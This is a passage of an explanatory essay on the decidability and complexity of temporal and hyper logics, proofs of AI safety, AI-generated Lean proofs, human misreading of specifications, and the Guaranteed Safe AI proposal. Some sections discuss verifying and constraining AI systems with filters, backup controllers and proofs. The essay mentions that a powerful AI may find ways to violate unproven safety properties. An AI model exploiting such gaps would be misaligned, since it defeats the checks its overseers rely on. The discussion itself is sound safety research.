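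| Least-fixed-point fragment | Σ²₁-complete | second-order arithmetic | second-order arithmetic |

*PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. For LTL model checking, the time is exponential only in the length of the formula, which is usually short, and proportional to the size of the system.

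*Tower-complete* problems are decidable but can take far longer. A tower of exponentials starts with 2 and raises 2 to the previous number at each step, which gives 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. No tower of fixed height bounds the running time of a Tower-complete problem, because the height needed grows with the input. With HyperLTL, the height depends on how often the formula switches between "for every run" and "there is a run". The secrecy formula for the robot's light never switches, so self-composition reduces it to LTL. Generalized noninterference switches once. Most requirements that people write down need only a short tower.

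The other entries in the table are undecidable. Logicians grade undecidable problems by the arithmetic it takes to state them:

- A Σ⁰₁ problem has the form "there is a number such that", followed by a condition that a computer can check. A search can confirm a "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Looking for a finite robot that satisfies a HyperLTL formula is like this, since a program can model-check one robot after another.
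- A Σ¹₁ problem has the form "there is a set of numbers such that", and the rest may quantify over numbers. HyperLTL satisfiability belongs here because a satisfiable formula always has a countable model, which a set of numbers can encode.
- A Σ²₁ problem has the form "there is a set of sets of numbers such that", and the rest may quantify over numbers and sets of numbers.
- *Truth in third-order arithmetic* is the problem of deciding any sentence about addition and multiplication that quantifies over numbers, sets of numbers and sets of sets of numbers, in any combination. Second-order arithmetic leaves out the sets of sets.

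To prove that Hyper²LTL is as hard as third-order arithmetic, Frenkel and colleagues let each run stand for the set of numbers n for which a signal x is on at step n. A run on which x is on exactly once then stands for a single number, and a set of runs stands for a set of sets. If π stands for a number and π′ for a set, "the number is in the set" becomes F (x_π ∧ x_π′). They encode addition and multiplication as a set of runs that each mark three steps and carry the label "sum" or "product". A HyperLTL formula can require this set to contain exactly the correct sums and products. They can then translate any sentence of third-order arithmetic into Hyper²LTL, one quantifier at a time.

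The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute, is a sentence of third-order arithmetic. It can therefore be encoded as a finite transition system and a Hyper²LTL formula that the system satisfies exactly if the hypothesis is true. The formula is not a realistic requirement for a robot, but a general model checker for Hyper²LTL would have to handle it.

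Restricting the quantifiers to smallest or largest sets that satisfy some condition does not lower the cost at all. The least-fixed-point fragment is cheaper because its quantifiers no longer choose among sets, but it remains far from decidable. Rules for adding runs can still build a multiplication table. From the runs for "a × b = c" and "c + a = d", for example, a rule can add the run for "a × (b + 1) = d". (Papers that give Σ¹₁ for model checking this fragment rely on an older bound.)

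If the sets in this fragment may contain only the system's own runs, satisfiability drops to Σ¹₁ and becomes easier than model checking. Every satisfiable formula then has a countable model, whereas a finite system given for model checking may have uncountably many runs.

Replacing the set quantifier with an operator for common knowledge does not solve the problem either. Finkbeiner and colleagues cite a result that model checking LTL with operators for knowledge and common knowledge is undecidable, and that removing either "until" or common knowledge makes it decidable.

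### Cost does not simply rise with order

Church and Turing showed independently in 1936 that even for first-order logic, no algorithm can decide which sentences are true in every structure. But Büchi found an algorithm that decides every sentence of monadic second-order logic about the steps of a run, and Rabin found one in 1969 for the infinite tree in which every node has two successors.

The difference comes from the structures. With an unrestricted two-place relation, a first-order sentence can describe a whole computation as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a construction of this kind. The sentence requires that the first row show the program's input, that each later row follow from the previous one by the program's rules, and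 that some row show the program halted. It has a finite model exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

Monadic second-order logic can't encode a table of rows and columns in a run, which is a single sequence of steps. Quantified sets can mark the steps, but each formula has a fixed number of sets, so each step carries limited information and a finite automaton can check the marks from left to right. Büchi's method turns the formula into an automaton and tests whether it accepts any run. Rabin's method does the same for trees, using automata that read them. The logic is undecidable on grids of unbounded size, where it can encode such a table.

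Checking these logics is decidable, but the automata can grow into a tower of exponentials, as with Strategy Logic. The problem is *non-elementary*, meaning that no algorithm can always avoid such a tower.

Expressive power does not determine how hard a logic is to check either. LTL and first-order logic over the order of the steps express exactly the same properties of a run. Satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete, but Stockmeyer proved in 1974 that for this first-order logic it is non-elementary. A first-order sentence can be enormously shorter than any equivalent LTL formula, so a decision procedure can need far more time and memory relative to the sentence's length.

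### Finite records of runs

Checking a formula on a finite structure may be slow, but it is always possible, whatever the order of the quantifiers. A robot with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, and a program can try them all. Hyper²LTL is undecidable because even a small system can have infinitely many runs. A monitor's log is finite, however, because it holds only the finished runs the monitor has seen. Finkbeiner and colleagues studied model checking on two structures that monitors use to store this log.

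In a *tree-shaped* structure, runs can share a beginning, but they never rejoin after they split. A tree with n states has at most n runs. In an *acyclic* structure, runs can also share their endings. A log of every combination of twenty yes-or-no events has 1,048,576 runs, but an acyclic structure can store it in 41 states. In both kinds of structure, a final state can repeat forever.

The table gives the complexity of checking a fixed formula as a function of the structure's size, because a monitor repeatedly checks the same formula against a growing log.

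| Logic | Tree-shaped | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|
| HyperLTL | logarithmic memory | polynomial memory |
| Least-fixed-point fragment | polynomial time | exponential time |
| Hyper²LTL | polynomial memory | exponential memory |

On a tree, the algorithm for the fragment marks the runs in the quantified set and applies the rules until they add no new runs. With 40 runs, this takes at most 40 rounds. Full Hyper²LTL may require trying every set of runs, and 40 runs form about a trillion sets. Even when all the set quantifiers are "there is", the problem on trees is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" quantifiers over sets moves the problem one level up a hierarchy of classes that computer scientists believe are increasingly hard.

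These results help explain why the monitor MoSo coped far better with fixed points than with arbitrary sets. They also show that compressing a monitor's log by merging common endings can shrink it exponentially, but checking it can then take exponentially longer relative to its new size. The fragment's advantage also depends on keeping the formula short. If the formula's length counts as part of the input, model checking on trees is PSPACE-complete for both the fragment and the full logic.

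### Does every true safety property have a proof?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI systems run only code that carries a machine-checkable proof of safety. One of its arguments uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Since computers have only finitely many states, the paper argues, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how.

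If a first-order theory of the robot does not prove that the robot is safe, the completeness theorem guarantees that the theory has an unsafe model, but that model may not describe the real robot. Suppose the robot that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic starts its motor during a stop command, instead of parking, if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this robot is safe, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. In the unsafe model, the motor starts at a non-standard step, which no attacker can make a real robot reach.

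A stronger theory can prove that this robot is safe, but the same construction then produces another safe robot that the stronger theory cannot prove safe. This happens for every consistent theory whose axioms a machine can recognise.

Second-order axioms under the standard semantics exclude the non-standard steps, but the argument still fails because the completeness theorem no longer applies. Gumbau Mezquita describes the choice between a complete proof system and axioms that uniquely characterize the natural numbers as a dilemma for anyone who wants to verify a general AI.

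Tegmark and Omohundro's remark about finitely many states repairs the argument for a single, fully described computer. A list of all the states the computer can reach, with a check that each is safe, is already a proof, so the argument doesn't need any theorem of Gödel's. But a computer with one kilobyte of memory can have 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, so although the proof is certain to exist, it may be too long for anyone to write down. If engineers fail to find a shorter proof, that doesn't show there is a flaw.

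For a theorem about designs of every finite size, finiteness even makes proof harder, because first-order logic has a complete proof system only if infinite structures count as well. No proof system proves all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, a result that Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A search can confirm that a first-order sentence has a finite model by trying structures one after another. If a proof system could also confirm every case where a sentence has no finite model, running the two side by side would decide whether any given program halts, which no method can do.

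If the robot can violate a safety property, some finite run shows the violation, and a person or program can check that run. Some safe systems may have no proof, but this doesn't refute the proposal to deploy only code with a proof, which requires proofs only for the systems people want to use.

Such a proof covers a description of a machine. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but according to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of a Mars mission's risk of failure. Similarly, no theorem about the delivery robot's code covers a worn brake unless the model includes brake wear.

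### Rice's theorem

Another argument from logic leads to the opposite conclusion, that nobody can verify a powerful AI. By *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and only some programs have it.

No algorithm can decide for all robot software whether it obeys stop commands. For any program M, we can write robot software that runs M with the motor off and, if M halts, starts the motor and ignores all stop commands. This software is safe exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could recognise safe software could therefore also decide which programs halt, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

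The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. It also reports that researchers have verified programs as large as an operating system.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. But they point out that if developers start with components proved to have a property, and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it, every resulting system has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, and none of them has to be checked separately.

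The simplest design from Melo and colleagues puts a filter after a neural network. A "judge" program checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a default output that the judge is known to accept. For the robot, the filter could be a relay that cuts power to the motor whenever the stop command is in force. A proof that the motor is then off must describe the relay but can ignore the rest of the software. The network must always halt, or there will be no output to judge. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A filter also cannot determine whether the robot's light gives away the address, because it checks only the current run.

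One could instead test a network on every possible input, which is possible in principle if the network always halts. Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable. A camera image of only 100 black-and-white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible values.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee for one finite, halting system does not extend to the systems it may turn itself into, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether safety will survive the next self-modification. This is true if the system may change in any way. A developer can avoid the problem by accepting only updates that come with a proof, as in the designs for self-modifying agents, but this means rejecting some safe updates. The paper's broader conclusion, that verifiable safety and generality conflict, depends on the assumption that the verifier must classify every system it is given.

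### How proof assistants work without a decision procedure

No algorithm can determine whether any given statement is a theorem of higher-order logic, but engineers prove theorems in it every day because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a checker only has to confirm that each step of a given proof follows a rule. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

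A proof assistant separates search from checking. In HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, a theorem is a type of data that only the *kernel*, a small part of the program, can create, by applying a few basic rules. Users and other programs may search for a proof in any way. A faulty search program may fail to find a proof, but it cannot create a false theorem unless the kernel has a bug.

Lean, another proof assistant, uses a *type theory* in which each statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks a proof by computing the expression's type and comparing it with the statement.

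When a proof uses a second-order premise such as induction, the hard step is usually choosing the set to apply it to. In the proof that the delivery robot stays off the stairs, that set is the inductive invariant. Once a person or program proposes a set, the kernel substitutes it for the variable X, often leaving a first-order problem that an automatic prover can solve. The user writes the main steps of the proof and leaves the small ones to the machine.

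Formal verification used to take a great deal of labour. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the verification of the operating-system kernel seL4 as a gigantic human effort, and they expected verified systems to become common only if AI took over both the code and the proofs.

### What AI provers have changed

As of late 2026, AI can produce formal proofs on a scale that no human team has attempted. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI.

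Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on November 21. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof from an exported file, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

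*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to go through the whole exported proof.

Two of the checkers are themselves verified software. They come with formal proofs, assuming set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Testing could not have established this property, because it covers every proof that anyone might submit.

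Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proofs about ordinary software tend to need few new mathematical ideas but a great many invariants and special cases. A system that can produce 17 million correct lines seems well suited to that work, so the labour of proof is probably no longer a strong reason to avoid expressive logics. Padon and colleagues rewrote their account of Paxos to fit a decidable fragment so that a solver could always finish. An engineer with a capable AI prover may prefer to leave the formulas in their natural form and ask for a proof in higher-order logic.

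AI provers do not make undecidable problems decidable, and a failed search is hard to interpret. If an AI works for a week without finding a proof that the robot can always be stopped, the requirement may be false, the axioms may be too weak, or the proof may just be difficult. Given enough time and memory, a model checker for a decidable logic either confirms the requirement or shows that it fails, often with a run that the engineer can use to repair the design. A design has mistakes in it most of the time, and while it does, getting a definite answer is worth some loss of expressive power.

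## Whether the formula says what people meant

A definite answer is useful only if the formula means what the robot's owner wanted. Sometimes the logic is too weak to express the requirement, so the engineer checks a substitute. The engineer can also write the wrong formula in a logic that is strong enough.

Suppose the owner wants visitors to learn nothing about a parcel's address from the light on the robot's lid, and the engineer's model checker accepts only LTL. No LTL formula about the robot's runs expresses this, because the requirement compares runs. The engineer settles for a rule that the light may change only when the stop command starts or ends:

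G ((Green ↔ X Green) ∨ (Stop ↔ X ¬Stop))

A light that stays green on every eastern trip and red on every western one satisfies the formula, because it never changes during a trip. But visitors can still tell from its color where the parcel is going.

Now suppose the owner wants the robot to park eventually after any stop command. LTL can express this as G (Stop → F Parked), but the engineer leaves out the G:

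Stop → F Parked

Without the G, the formula only covers a command given at step 0. If nobody gives a command at that step, the formula is true whatever happens later, even if the robot ignores every subsequent command.

With a more expressive logic, the engineer could have stated the requirement about the light but could still have left out the G. Such mistakes might be more common in that logic if its formulas are harder to read.

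### How well people read and write temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students and researchers on LTL. They got the idea from a talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and neither he nor the audience noticed. A class of 90 students helped produce the questions. Three later groups translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. The table gives the share of wrong translations.

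| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

All the researchers had seen LTL before, but they still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", as in the parking example. In reading them, "until" caused the most trouble. The formula Slow U Docked requires the robot to dock at some point, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 researchers made the kind of error that would let it drive slowly forever.

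Some people added operators that did not belong, as in (G Red) U ¬Red. Greenman and colleagues describe this formula as unsatisfiable, but it is true of any run on which the red light is off at step 0. Their mistake also suggests that LTL formulas are easy to misread. Seven answers wrongly claimed that LTL could not express a requirement, so people can evidently mistake their own difficulty for a limit of the logic. However, the students could check only the syntax of their answers, and a tool that showed them example runs might have helped them catch some of the errors.

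An owner who approves a specification has a harder task than these participants, because the owner must judge every run that the specification allows. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this kind of judgment with *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adds time limits and numerical comparisons to LTL. Sixty-two adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag. Each position came with a specification for one team's plans, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

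Participants got 45% right on average, and guessing among three answers would give about a third. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so the unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle.

People also tended to err in the dangerous direction. They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

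In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgments of specifications by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as "valid" or "invalid". Some had to draw three winning runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". Part of this group was also told whether the runs they drew met the specification. A control group drew no runs.

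The control group scored 62%, those who drew runs without feedback 66%, and those who drew them with feedback 67%. The differences were not significant, but drawing roughly doubled the time people took. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. Without feedback, 34% of the runs that people drew broke the specification. When a specification was flawed, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that met it, presumably because they took three winning runs as evidence that all runs win.

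One participant used a better method. They imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and checked whether the rules would let it. A model checker automates this search.

In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), however, people with no training in logic used an interface to read and write queries in LTL over finite runs, and did both well. Their mistakes were mostly about details such as whether one car was behind another. But a query asks for examples of some behaviour, so users can spot a badly worded one from the examples it returns. With a safety requirement, they may not notice bad wording until the robot does something wrong.

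### The missing experiments on stronger logics

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on hyperproperties or on specifications in higher-order logic. The closest for hyperproperties is a small study in *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (2021). Its tool, HyperVis, displays two runs that together violate a HyperLTL formula and highlights the steps and parts of the formula responsible. Six people who already knew the subject worked through three examples, one of which required them to repair the formula. All six found the violations, including one that involved 50 propositions over 29 steps. The study had no comparison group, and its participants started from a counterexample, which an engineer doesn't get when the formula is too weak.

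The closest evidence on logics that quantify over sets is about Z, a specification language built on typed set theory. Siu and colleagues describe a study in which students on a specification course interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time, its implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In another study they describe, trained computer scientists reverted to everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned familiar things. Neither study isolates the effect of quantifying over a set or a function.

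Research on mathematics students gives a better idea of what to expect, because the stronger logics rely heavily on alternating quantifiers. Vroom (2022), in *A functional perspective on student thinking about the grammar*, reviews evidence that novices tend to read "there is a y such that for all x" as "for all x there is a y". Consider a technician who wants to know when it is safe to approach the robot:

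- There is a step at which the robot is parked on every run.
- On every run there is a step at which the robot is parked.

The technician can learn when to go only from the first sentence. Someone who thinks both sentences mean the same thing would accept a proof of the second as a proof of the first.

*Assessing the influence of syntax, semantics, and pragmatics* (2020) found that students' readings depended more on the mathematical context than on the order of the quantifiers. After a course on proof, they paid more attention to a statement's structure. Engineers who use HyperLTL or Strategy Logic have presumably had such training, so they may misread the order of quantifiers less often. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving these engineers Greenman and colleagues' three tasks with HyperLTL formulas.

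### Language models as translators

Engineers can now ask a language model to write the formula, but someone still has to decide whether the translation is faithful. Researchers have tried several ways of scoring faithfulness.

*LTLGuard* (2026) counts a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to an expected formula, meaning both are true of exactly the same runs. It tests small models with aids that include retrieving relevant worked examples and keeping the output within LTL's grammar. These aids raised Mistral-Nemo-12B's score from 31.4% to 67.1%. With all the aids, 92.8% of the formulas from the smaller Mistral-7B were grammatical but only 38.5% were correct, so more than half would have passed a syntax check while meaning the wrong thing.

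*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also scores by equivalence. On its benchmark, GPT-4o scored 8.3%, or 14.7% after seeing five examples, mostly because its proposition names did not match the ones supplied. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and *LTLGuard* deliberately uses small models, so neither result is good evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Scoring a translation by its equivalence to an expected formula measures faithfulness only if the expected formula is right, and English requirements are often ambiguous. One benchmark that *LTLGuard* uses accepts only the expert's intended meaning, even when another reading is plausible. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with formulas and turning them into English with templates such as "always φ holds". It also uses paraphrases to vary the wording and includes some human checks.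 But the resulting sentences already have the structure of a formula, which sentences written by an owner may lack.

Equivalence also gets harder to test as the logic gets stronger. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers ATL and ATL*, uses six language models as judges and compares their verdicts with those of experts. It uses models partly because deciding equivalence for ATL* takes a lot of computation, and partly because a faithful translation may use different names. No algorithm can decide equivalence for HyperLTL, because a formula is equivalent to "false" exactly when no set of runs satisfies it, and HyperLTL satisfiability is undecidable.

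The same is true of statements in Lean, although a prover can sometimes prove two of them equivalent. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified in November 2026, avoided this difficulty because its statement came from Lean's library, where experts had already vetted it. A building's rules for its delivery robot have not been vetted this way, and the people who know what the rules should mean may not be able to read Lean.

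*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to help such people by having the model explain which part of the sentence became which part of the formula. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. An explanation alone may not be enough, since an English version did little to help the participants in Siu and colleagues' study.

A more promising approach asks people only about behaviour. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user accepts or rejects example runs and never sees a formula. In one example, the user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejects a pickup and a delivery at the same step. At one point the program's hypothesis is

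G (pickup → F X deliver)

which requires a delivery at some step after every pickup. The program then looks for a run on which this formula and a rival disagree, and finds "pickup, pickup, deliver". The hypothesis allows this run, since the delivery comes after both pickups. The user rejects it, so the hypothesis is wrong.

Each question concerns a single run, which suits people much better than judging a whole specification but means the method cannot discover a requirement that compares runs. To teach a program the requirement about the light, the user would have to accept a robot that always shows green and a robot that always shows red, but reject one that shows green for east and red for west. The questions would therefore have to be about sets of runs, which are harder to display and judge.

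### Hidden encodings and tests of consequences

People who favour expressive logics can argue that a formula close to the original sentence leaves less room for mistakes. Suppose an engineer working in first-order logic adds a symbol Reach with Lev-Ami and colleagues' basic axiom. If the system has cycles, an incorrect relation can also satisfy this axiom. When the engineer uses a solver to design a robot that can reach a stopped state from every state, the solver may return one that alternates forever between two states with its motor running. The second-order definition of reachability, or the operator TC, rules this design out.

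The second-order definition is harder to read than the faulty axiom, but most people don't need to read it. Once an expert has checked it, everybody else can write Reach, or use a logic that has reachability built in and write AG EF stopped. That formula is shorter than many in LTL, although first-order logic cannot express it. So the readability of a specification depends at least as much on its definitions and operators as on the strength of the logic. Strings of alternating quantifiers over runs or strategies are harder to make readable, since nobody has yet found short names for most of them.

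A second argument is that engineers can test a formula by deriving its consequences. The engineer who wrote Stop → F Parked could check whether it implies that the robot parks after a command at step 1. A model checker would return a run in which the command comes at step 1 and the robot never parks. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a similar tool for STL that generates an example signal satisfying a formula, so that the formula's writer can compare the signal with what they meant. The tool's creators found it useful for their own formulas, even though they had a background in logic.

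This argument does not obviously favour expressive logics. Researchers have used provers and model finders to test ethical theories in higher-order logic, as with Gewirth's principle, but those tools may run forever without an answer. For LTL, an algorithm can settle every such question. A stronger logic lets an engineer check whether a substitute is good enough. In HyperLTL, the engineer can write down both the rule about when the light may change and the secrecy requirement, and ask whether the rule implies secrecy. The green run and the red run together show that it does not. The rule "the light is always green" does imply secrecy, so an engineer who chooses it can establish secrecy by checking that rule with an ordinary LTL checker.

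A proof of the wrong formula can do more damage than no proof, because people stop looking for faults. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve flawed specifications even without seeing a proof. AI provers increase the danger because they can now produce long proofs that nobody reads. One precaution is to run the same check on a deliberately broken robot. If a robot that ignores every stop command still passes, the formula is wrong, even if the proof is valid.

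### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

This bears on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes making formal specifications central to AI safety. The family of approaches it describes has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* certifies that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may be a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation. The paper uses "safety" to mean the most important requirements of any kind, rather than in Alpern and Schneider's technical sense. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has backed the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

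Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that modelling the world and specifying what people want, which come before the proof, are the greatest difficulties. He does not expect "strong guarantees that drones will never harm people". Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. Their example is a requirement that a system never do anything that might plausibly harm a human, and they admit that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general. When no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several at once or a probability distribution over specifications.

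*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers several replies. The most persuasive is that engineers can list the states a system must avoid in a particular setting, erring on the side of caution, instead of defining harm. For example, showing that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell would be enough to show that it cannot infect people, with no need to simulate a human body. This test would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

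A cautious rule for the delivery robot might be that it never moves faster than walking pace within two metres of a person. This is an invariant, and propositional logic is enough to state it once the robot's sensors supply the facts. The rule forbids a lot of harmless driving. It also allows the robot to park across a fire exit, so somebody has to think of that and add another rule.

Another reply relies on a backup controller. An advanced AI system drives the robot, and a simple program that engineers trust can take over. The verifier then only has to show that the robot stays in states from which the backup can return it to safety. Recoverability is a reachability requirement, much like AG EF stopped, so the theory of expressive logics is directly useful here. Because the backup is a fixed program, the engineers do not need a quantifier over strategies, but they still need to specify which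 states are safe.

The response also proposes that narrow AI systems look for surprising implications of a specification and show them to people. This again tests a specification by its consequences, and Hurley and colleagues likewise suggest showing people edge cases that a computer has found. This seems the most useful of the proposals for making a formula match what people meant, because a computer does the searching that people did so badly.

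The response concedes part of Dickson's case by recommending the approach for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It also argues that other methods of AI safety face the same gap, while an explicit specification at least lets outsiders inspect it. That is true, but the STL experiments suggest that inspection by unaided readers is less useful than its advocates suppose.

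More expressive logic would do little to meet Dickson's objection. "The robot never harms anyone" is a short first-order sentence:

∀p ∀t ¬Harms(robot, p, t)

The difficulty is in defining Harms, and a stronger logic helps with one part of the definition. On a common view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This compares the actual run with one that did not happen. No condition on a single run can express that comparison, but a logic with an operator for "if φ had been true" can.

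But suppose two robots are rolling towards a visitor, and one knocks her down a moment before the other would have. She would have been hurt just as badly without the robot that hit her, so by this definition it did her no harm. The definition is therefore wrong, even though the logic expresses it correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal theories of causation and harm that are meant to improve on it, but somebody still has to specify what makes a person worse off. A model finder might turn up the case of the two robots before it actually happened, which is probably the most that a better logic can contribute.
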